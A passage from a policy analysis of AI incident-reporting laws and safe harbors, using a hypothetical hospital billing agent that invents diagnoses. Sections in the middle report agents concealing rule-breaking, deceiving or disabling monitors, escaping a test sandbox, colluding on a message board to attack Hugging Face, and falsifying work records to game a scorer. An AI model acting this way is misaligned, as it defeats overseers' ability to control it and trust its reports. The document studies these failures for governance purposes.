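The same approach could hide much about an AI failure. If the billing contractor's lawyer told investigators not to write down whether the agent's training had caused the false diagnoses, the hospital might recover its money while the vendor sold the same agent to someone else. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping breach investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

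### What the new AI laws ask

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

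The law covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

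This fourth category is unusual because it makes a form of misaligned behavior reportable before anyone has been harmed. But it covers only deception of the developer. A model that deceived the billing contractor or the hospital would not qualify, however clear the evidence.

A developer must report an incident after "discovering" it, and the law does not specify that this includes incidents that reasonable diligence would have revealed. It does require some looking from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Each company writes its own plan, so the amount of looking will vary.

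Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, give a reason to worry about plans of this sort. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They warn that AI companies could repeat the pattern with internal-only systems that regulators never see. California's summaries of internal risks should help, but the developer still decides what to examine.

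New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also applies to large frontier developers. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Her office described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. The earlier wording would be harder to evade, because a developer can put off making a determination, as GM's committee did, more easily than it can put off receiving the facts.

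The EU's AI Act covers more organizations. Its strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Under Article 73, the *provider* (the company that puts the system on the market) must report a serious incident to the national authorities once it finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It must normally do so within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

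A provider's reporting deadline can therefore start running because of something its customer knows, so the provider has good reason to give customers a way to tell it. Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after sale. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider and the authorities immediately once they have identified a serious incident. If the instructions are vague, a deployer may not monitor very much and so may identify no incidents to report.

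In draft guidance on Article 73 published in September 2025, the European Commission interpreted the law's term "indirect" harm broadly enough to cover a doctor who makes a harmful decision after an AI system misreads a scan. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a person made the final decision.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they will start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate.

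The public cannot yet see how the AI laws work. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027, so nobody outside the state government can count the incidents that developers reported to it in 2026, or tell whether a low number would be due to safe models or to developers having discovered little. New York's law cannot produce any filings before 2027.

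### When a contractor's agent fails

None of these AI laws would require anyone to report the agent that adds false diagnoses to hospital bills. The vendor, the contractor and the hospital are not frontier developers. The model's developer may be one, but a few million dollars of false claims is far below California's threshold. The outcome would be little different if the hospital were in Europe, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary billing.

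The outcome is different if a European employer hires a recruitment agency whose AI agent illegally rejects older applicants, because the AI Act counts a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident.

| Organization | Billing agent in the United States | Hiring agent in the EU, once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No duty unless the incident meets California's or New York's definition | Reports to the EU's AI Office if its model is among the most capable and led to the incident |
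| Software vendor | No duty under the AI laws | Reports to national authorities within 15 days |
| Contractor using the agent | No duty under the AI laws | Tells the vendor and the authorities once it has identified the incident |
| Buyer of the service | Must return Medicare overpayments it has identified | Probably no duty, if only the contractor uses the system |

In the American case, the only organization with a clear duty to report anything is the hospital, which is furthest from the model. That duty comes from Medicare's 60-day rule, which covers overpayments. The hospital could repay every dollar and give "coding error" as the reason without knowing that an AI agent was involved.

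In the European case, the employer has the least responsibility, even though it chose the agency and will make the hires. It may also be the first to notice that nobody over 50 reaches an interview. The rules require the agency and the vendor to act on that pattern, but the employer doesn't have to tell anyone about it unless a contract says so.

### The case for waiting until a firm knows

The simplest argument for knowledge triggers is that nobody can report what they don't know. GM's engineers in 2005 seem to have honestly believed that a stalling car was an inconvenience. A court looking back from 2014 could see much more easily than the engineers could that the airbag wiring was important. If the law punishes firms for what they should have known, it will punish some of them for judgments that looked reasonable at the time.

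A broader trigger can also discourage a firm from reporting a problem that it finds late. Suppose the contractor discovers in June that its agent has been leaking records, and realizes that a careful firm would have noticed in January. Under an actual-knowledge rule, it can comply by reporting within 72 hours of the discovery. Under a constructive-knowledge rule, it has already missed the deadline, and its report would be evidence of that. If it thinks nobody else will find out, it may keep quiet. An actual-knowledge rule therefore makes a late discovery safer to report, but it also protects firms that avoid looking for problems. Which effect matters more depends largely on how likely outsiders are to notice the problem.

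Regulators can also receive more reports than they can use. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's data protection regulator said it was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and about a third of the calls concerned breaches that did not need to be reported. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that firms report to regulators only breaches likely to put people at high risk, and that the deadline be extended from 72 hours to 96. The problem could be much larger with AI. If one in 10,000 of Medicare's billion or so annual claims led to an incident report, the agency would receive 100,000 reports a year.

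A regulator can also miss a serious warning it already has. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) found that NHTSA had failed to analyze information that could have exposed GM's defect. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014) quotes the committee's staff as finding that the agency had enough information by 2007 to identify a possible defect but never explored the link in the Wisconsin trooper's report. More reports from GM might have helped, but the agency also needed people who could connect the reports it already had.

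Concern about too many reports is a better reason to define incidents narrowly than to require reports only of incidents a firm knows about. A law could require reports only of serious harm and still treat a firm as knowing about serious harm it should have found. California defines incidents narrowly and requires a report only once a developer discovers one. Its Office of Emergency Services is therefore unlikely to receive too many reports, but it may never learn of an incident that a developer failed to look for.

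The law can still impose duties on a firm that didn't know about an incident when it happened. Under the consumer product rule, a company that receives a complaint or some other warning has time to investigate, after which the rule treats it as knowing the result. Like Germany's supply chain law, the rule is weak because it depends on that first warning. A hospital that has contracted out its billing may no longer employ anyone who sees both the claims and the doctors' notes, so there may be nobody to notice a mismatch and raise a warning.

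## How could misaligned behavior pass through a chain without anyone noticing?

When the agent invents a diagnosis, the condition appears in the claim but not in the doctor's notes, and the model may have written out its reasons for adding it. In the hospital chain, different organizations hold different pieces of this evidence, and some of it disappears. The table shows who can see what under contract terms that are again hypothetical.

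| Party | Doctor's notes | Claims | Model's written reasoning | Logs of the agent's steps | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Held for 30 days, normally unread | Held for 30 days, normally unread | Held for 30 days, normally unread | Only calls to its model | Only from the vendor |
| Software vendor | No | No | No | Yes, without the text | From contractors |
| Billing contractor | Yes | Yes | No | No | From the hospital and insurers |
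| Hospital group | Yes | Copies | No | No | From staff and patients |
| Medicare and other insurers | Only in an audit | Yes, from many hospitals | No | No | From patients |
| Patients | On request | A summary | No | No | Only their own |

The model developer has the most complete record, because the notes, the claims and the reasoning all pass through its computers. But it has promised to delete customer data after 30 days, and its staff may open that data only to investigate abuse of the service. A billing agent drafting claims looks like ordinary use. The developer also never learns which claims the insurers paid.

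The vendor's engineers might recognize the problem fastest, but they can't read the notes or the claims because the vendor sold the agent on "eyes off" terms. The developer gives customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, to protect its trade secrets. The vendor's staff can't read that summary either, because it repeats parts of the notes.

Developers guard raw reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied an incident at OpenAI for METR, an organization that tests AI models. OpenAI let them read all the raw reasoning but publish only thirty excerpts, to protect its intellectual property.

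The billing contractor can compare the doctors' notes with the claims, but it judges the agent by how many claims insurers pay. The hospital group also has both, but the doctors who wrote the notes don't read the claims, and the managers don't know that an agent drafts them. Insurers receive claims from many hospitals and can't tell which software drafted each one.

### Four gaps

*No access* is the vendor's problem, because its contract keeps the people who know the agent best from reading what it writes.

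*No record* is a different problem, because permission to look doesn't help once the evidence is gone. Suppose the two clerks notice in March that some of January's claims contain invented diagnoses. The hospital can still prove that the claims don't match the notes. But the developer deleted the agent's reasoning in February, so nobody can tell whether the agent misread the notes or added the diagnoses to increase the payment. Keeping the reasoning longer, however, would weaken patients' privacy.

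The contractor has *no duty to look*. It has both the notes and the claims and could compare them, but its contract requires only that the claims be accurate, not that it check them regularly. Most reporting duties don't require it to check either, because they begin only when a firm knows of a problem.

The last gap is that *nobody combines the signs*. A clerk sees one strange claim, an insurer's analyst sees that average payments have risen, and an engineer at the vendor sees that the agent sometimes takes an extra step. Each sign has an innocent explanation. Better access, longer records and a duty to look would not close this gap alone, because everyone could look carefully and still see only one sign.

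### Ten cases among fifty contractors

Suppose the vendor sells its agent to 50 contractors, each of which uses it for 4,000 claims a month. The agent invents a diagnosis once in every 20,000 claims. Each contractor can then expect 4,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.2 cases a month.

If the cases are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events, gives the chance that a contractor has two or more:

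1 − *e*^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%

In an average month, the whole chain would have ten cases. About 41 of the 50 contractors would have none, eight would have one, and one would have two or more.

A contractor that finds one bad claim will probably correct it and assume the agent made a one-off mistake. Eight contractors could do this in the same month without any of them acting unreasonably. There is a 59% chance that at least one contractor has two or more cases, but two odd claims out of 4,000 might not worry its managers much either.

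So far this assumes that every contractor checks every claim. If they check only a random sample, they find fewer cases.

| Share of claims checked | Chance that a given contractor finds two or more | Average number found across the chain | Chance that the pooled reports include two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 2 | 59% |
| 5% | 0.005% | 0.5 | 9% |

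Pooling reports loses most of its large benefit when people rarely check. A regulator that collected reports from all 50 contractors could still see nothing unusual if each checked only one claim in 20.

The reports also have to describe what went wrong. Suppose the agent makes an ordinary mistake once in 400 claims, and these mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower the bill. Across 200,000 claims, it would make 500 such mistakes, and about 250 would raise the bill. With the ten invented diagnoses added, about 260 of 510 mistakes would raise the bill, or 51%, which nobody could distinguish from chance. But if the contractors report diagnoses missing from the notes as a separate kind of mistake, the pool contains ten of them, and all ten raise the bill. If mistakes of that kind were equally likely to raise or lower the bill, the chance of all ten raising it would be 1 in 1,024.

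The vendor is the obvious organization to collect these reports because all 50 contractors are its customers, but the reports would be evidence that its own attestation was wrong. Insurers have the claims but would need to know which ones the agent drafted. The contractors compete with each other and have little reason to share their mistakes.

Detection would sometimes be easier than the example suggests. If the agent invented diagnoses mainly for kidney patients, a contractor that specialized in kidney clinics might see several cases in a month and work out the pattern on its own.

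### When failure looks like success

Ordinary mistakes tend to get noticed because some of them hurt the people who check. When the agent leaves out a diagnosis, the hospital loses money and complains. When it garbles a code, the insurer rejects the claim. The contractor hears about both and can ask the vendor to fix them.

Invented diagnoses do not produce these complaints. The claims are plausible, insurers pay them, and the contractor's figures improve. A contractor that checks only results may conclude that this agent is better than an honest one. To detect the invented diagnoses, it would have to read the notes or the model's reasoning and check how the agent reached each result.

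The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that a rule applied and that it could safely refuse to continue. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its answer to the user. Someone reading only the answer would have seen a finished task. This is one small demonstration, and it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs.

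METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. METR knew of no agent outside an artificial scenario that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It also found that the most advanced models rely on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. Companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, although the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them.

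This makes the model's written reasoning the most useful evidence in the hospital chain, and only the developer has it. Training can also make that reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an October safety report on a small training run in which Google penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

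### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, misaligned behavior at one company reached another before the first understood what was happening. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

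Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The tests show the weakness of checking only results. To pass, an agent had to produce a piece of data meant to prove it had carried out a particular hack. Within hours, agents found a way to produce the data without doing the hack. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted this. But the agents wrongly expected the scorer to read the records of their work as well, so they researched how to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained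 falsifications, all of them small.

According to a reader discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, the investigators reported that agents only rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by humans. A record falsified for other reasons can still mislead a human reader.

The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its tests.

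OpenAI had seen several signs by then, according to its technical report on the incident. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

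On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a software service the agents shared. They took the service offline, made repairs, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started using a new message board the next day. The OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating or why this mattered.

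Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start another investigation, and its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, they learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack. The two companies did not realize until then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

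OpenAI had records and access to its agents' activity, and its staff looked into the alerts. The main failure was in combining what different people had seen, even though most of them worked for the same company. In the hospital chain, the same signs would be spread across several companies with confidentiality terms between them.

The comparison has limits, because these were internal tests rather than a product. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In a later experiment, running models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a vendor building a billing agent may write its own software and instructions, so the hospital can't assume the same reduction.

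### Who held the records

Hugging Face had the records of what happened on its own servers, but OpenAI had almost everything that could explain why, so METR's investigators depended on OpenAI. They spent six days at its offices and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

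Some LessWrong readers thought this gave OpenAI too much control. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same people next time. The investigators acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations had affected some of their drafting choices, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI invited them back twice when they said the data was incomplete.

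The investigators had access to more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to study activity mostly from a single week. A hospital group that wanted to know why an agent had added one diagnosis would have far less money and no right to the transcripts.

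Another reader on LessWrong pointed out that coordination between agents may not be visible in any single transcript. An employee handling alerts from hundreds of agents would mostly read summaries written by other models and might never notice the coordination. This is the same problem as the 50 contractors, but inside one company's monitoring system.

METR has since asked for more in future cases, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data to see how often similar incidents happened before, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). The training data searches matter most for a buyer because they could show that a fault existed before the developer sold access to the model.

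### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

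OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company's response to the incident had been extensive and transparent. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" but conceded that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

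METR's August investigation doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, because its scope excluded the two most relevant subjects, the earlier incidents during training and the way OpenAI had investigated. One of the investigators later wrote a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If a specialist in AI risk was surprised, "entirely foreseeable" sounds too strong for an attack by 700 cooperating agents.

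By July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test had set up a message board and that someone or something had taken control of a shared service. California therefore has a stronger case for a narrower claim, that a careful company could have expected more trouble of that general kind when it restarted the tests two days later, even if it couldn't have predicted the target or the scale. However, OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents then used a different flaw that it hadn't known about.

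California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Someone who missed a sign may have been careless or unlucky, while someone who ignored it may have preferred not to know what it meant. The public evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI missed the signs. Staff investigated the alerts in June and July, and the decision not to stop the test in June looks like poor judgment about facts they had, not an attempt to avoid learning more. No published message or testimony shows anyone at OpenAI declining to investigate for fear of what they would find. The lawsuit may yet produce such evidence, since it could give the state internal emails that METR's investigators had no mandate to examine.

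The other evidence from 2026 has the same limit. METR's progress report and the Gemini example are about how agents behave and whether monitoring catches them, so we can learn very little from them about why a manager didn't ask for a check.

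## Which safe harbors reward finding out, and which reward not looking?

A manager who fears what a check might find may be more willing to order one if a safe harbor makes the law more lenient toward people who look. But some well-known safe harbors protect firms that never look, so the important detail is what a firm must do to qualify.

### Protection for people who report

Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licenses, set up the program but had NASA receive the reports so that reporters could stay anonymous. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA removes the names and returns a time-stamped receipt to each reporter. The FAA can't use a report to punish anyone unless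 the report concerns a crime or an accident.

The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of a violation another way. The FAA may still find that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have no other violation on record from the previous five years, and must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of the date they became aware of it "or should have been aware." A pilot who ignored an obvious warning therefore can't count the 10 days from when someone complains.

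NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod. This is good evidence that people trust the program, but weaker evidence that it has made flying safer, since aircraft and training also improved over those fifty years. The program also does more to encourage pilots to report mistakes than to discover them, because a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude often knows it already.

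The audit policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does more to reward discovery. The EPA divides a fine into a part for the seriousness of the violation and a part that takes back what the violator saved by breaking the law. A company that finds its own violation through an environmental audit or a compliance system, and meets eight other conditions, pays none of the first part. A company that finds one by chance but meets the other conditions gets 75% off that part. The remaining 25% therefore rewards having a system for finding violations.

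The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it (usually within 60 days), and take steps to prevent another. It must also find the violation before a regulator probably would have, and through a check that the law did not already require. Repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm don't qualify. The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may exist, so a director can't delay the deadline by leaving a file unopened.

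Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused to reduce penalties because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. These figures don't show what the companies would have done without the offer of reduced penalties. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor and concerned missing paperwork more often than those the EPA found itself. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency seems to encourage disclosure, but it works best on companies that expect regulators to check.

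The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a safe harbor. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a *patient safety organization*, a federally listed group that studies errors from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged, so patients generally can't use it in a lawsuit. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, billing information or other original records, and a judge can release an analysis that contains evidence of a crime. Unlike the EPA's policy, the Act doesn't require the hospital to correct anything.

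In a 2019 review, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said the organization's feedback had helped prevent later errors. The 80% figure reflects hospitals' opinions, not counts of injured patients. If the billing agent's false diagnoses could lead to dangerous treatment, a hospital could probably study them under this privilege. It would have more trouble claiming the privilege for a study of overbilling alone.

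### Protection for services that don't look

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has a safe harbor for websites that store what their users upload. A site is not liable for users' infringement if it doesn't know about the infringement and removes the material promptly once it does. The site must also respond to copyright owners' notices and have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The Act expressly doesn't require a site to monitor its service to keep this protection.

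In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York decided how much a site could know before it lost the safe harbor. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, had sued YouTube over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. The court held that YouTube could keep its protection despite this general awareness, unless it knew of specific infringing clips or of facts that would make specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

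The court added that willful blindness to specific infringements could count as knowledge, but could not create a duty to monitor. It sent the case back because some internal emails discussed particular clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled the next year.

An employee who looks for infringing clips can therefore give the site a duty to remove them, which it otherwise wouldn't have until a notice arrived. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit also held that a website might lose the safe harbor because its moderators reviewed posts before publishing them.

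There is still a good argument for the rule. By 2010 YouTube was receiving more than 24 hours of video every minute, and it often couldn't tell whether a clip was legal, since Viacom had uploaded some of its own clips for publicity. Copyright owners were better placed to know, and they could watch the site and send notices. YouTube later built software that compares uploads with copyrighted works, so a firm may have business reasons to look even when the law doesn't require it to. The rule would work much worse in the hospital chain, because the patients who would need to send the notices never see the claims.

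Congress wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to solve a related problem. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it did not review the contents and had no reason to know of them. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court held CompuServe's competitor Prodigy responsible for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive language, and people who could delete posts.

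Until Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, online services could reduce their legal risk by not moderating. Under Section 230, courts can't treat a service as the publisher of what its users post, whether or not it moderates. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to make an exception for services that had received a complaint. It reasoned that if notice led to liability, every effort to investigate posts would give a service more notice and so more liability.

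Section 230 removed the penalty for looking but added no reward for it. A service that moderates carefully gets the same protection as one that ignores every complaint. As with the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision, knowing is safer for the firm, but victims gain only if the firm chooses to act.

### What protection would change for the hospital

Suppose a new law protects the hospital group if it asks about its contractor's agent and fixes any fault it finds. Victims can still sue, but the records of the inquiry can't raise their chance of winning above 30% or increase the damages.

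Asking and fixing still cost the hospital $80,000 on average, and it expects to pay 30% of the remaining $40,000 of harm, or $12,000. The law therefore lowers the cost of asking from $152,000 to $92,000. But not asking still costs only $60,000, so a hospital that cares only about money still won't ask.

The protection fails here because the fix is expensive. If the fix cost $100,000 instead of $300,000, asking would cost $112,000 without the protection and $52,000 with it, and the protected hospital would ask. It would do so for any fix that costs less than $140,000. Above that, it needs another reason to ask, such as a subsidy for the fix or a higher chance that victims will win without its records.

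A legislature would be making a mistake if it closed the gap by dropping the requirement to fix the fault. The table shows why, using the original $300,000 fix.

| What the hospital does | Its cost if protection requires a fix | Its cost if protection doesn't | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | $60,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Asks, and fixes an unsafe agent | $92,000 | $92,000 | $120,000 |
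| Asks, and leaves an unsafe agent running | $380,000 | $80,000 | $220,000 |

Without the requirement, a hospital that learned its agent was unsafe would leave it running, because the fix would cost $300,000 and save only $240,000 by reducing expected payments from $300,000 to $60,000. Everyone would then be worse off than if the hospital had never investigated, because the inquiry would have cost $20,000 and prevented nothing.

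With the requirement, a hospital that left the agent running would lose its protection. Victims would have a 90% chance of winning double damages, so the hospital would expect to pay $1.8 million, much more than fixing the agent would cost.

The requirement does make asking riskier for a small clinic that might not be able to afford $300,000. A sensible law would let the clinic keep its protection if it stopped using the agent instead.

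### AI rules and proposals

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans a short list of AI practices, such as using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A court can't hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through testing, or through an internal review if the defendant substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

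Read literally, the clause doesn't require the defendant to correct the violation, so a company could discover that its hiring software breaks the law, keep using it, and offer the discovery as its defense. A court might well resist that reading, since the same law sets fines of up to $40,000 a day for continued violations. Colorado's 2024 AI act had a similar but much better worded defense, which required the firm to discover *and cure* the violation.

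A firm that never looked for violations could still qualify for the defense in Texas, because it also covers violations the firm learns about from someone else's feedback. The firm may not even need the defense, since most of the bans require intent, the law presumes that a firm used reasonable care, and the attorney general must give every firm 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

The Texas defense would give the hospital group little protection. None of the law's bans covers false billing, and the defense applies only when the attorney general sues under this law, so a patient's lawyer could still use the test results in an ordinary lawsuit.

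Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, which would have made firms look for problems. Firms must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and explain its role if the outcome is bad. The law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

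The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a firm 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. The attorney general can refuse the 60 days if the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm that never looked for violations can therefore qualify, and is more certain of getting the 60 days than one that found a violation and was slow to correct it.

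The Colorado law also rewards component makers for not asking customers what they are building. A maker escapes the developer's duties if someone builds its component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge." But developers must tell customers about updates that they know or "reasonably should know" are likely to affect how the system performs. The notice and documentation rules largely exempt hospitals and the contractors that handle patient data for them, so the billing agent would be outside most of the law.

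The federal RISE Act would protect AI developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products at work. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Under the RISE Act, a developer would have to publish two documents to earn immunity from lawsuits over a product's errors: a *model card*, which describes the model and its performance, and a specification of how the model should behave. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could withhold parts of the specification only if they were trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. A developer that missed a 30-day deadline for updating these documents would lose its immunity for harm that the delay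 caused, according to Congress.wiki.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that the bill doesn't grant blanket immunity, because professionals would get the information they need to choose tools and still have to verify the output. However, the bill's main conditions concern what a developer publishes, not how hard it looks for faults. A developer that had done little testing could probably qualify with a thin model card, and would know of fewer faults to disclose in it. The bill would probably not cover the billing agent, since no doctor uses it to treat patients.

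California considered a stronger exchange and then dropped it. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm from an AI system that an approved private organization had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A developer that never looked for failures could have qualified only if an approved organization certified it anyway. But a certificate for the model would have shown little about the billing agent, because the vendor's later training caused the fault.

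*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a version of the bill without the immunity. That version created a commission to write standards for AI audits and provided that failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the two laws set criteria for approving verification organizations and require a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Neither article mentions protection from lawsuits. If the signed law offers none, a firm can't earn legal protection under SB 813 by looking for AI failures, and it loses nothing under the law by not looking.

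In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting outsiders who test a company's models. Many developers' terms of service forbid the kinds of testing that reveal dangerous behavior, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies.

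A developer that never tested its own models would get no protection under this proposal, but outsiders could do some of the testing, and their reports would give the developer actual knowledge of any failures they found. But the commitments are voluntary, so a developer that prefers not to know can decline to make them. The government has not filled this gap through copyright law either. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

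The proposal would also be less useful further down a deployment chain. A researcher can open an account with a model developer but can't easily get access to a billing agent that reads patients' records inside a contractor's business.

### What victims lose

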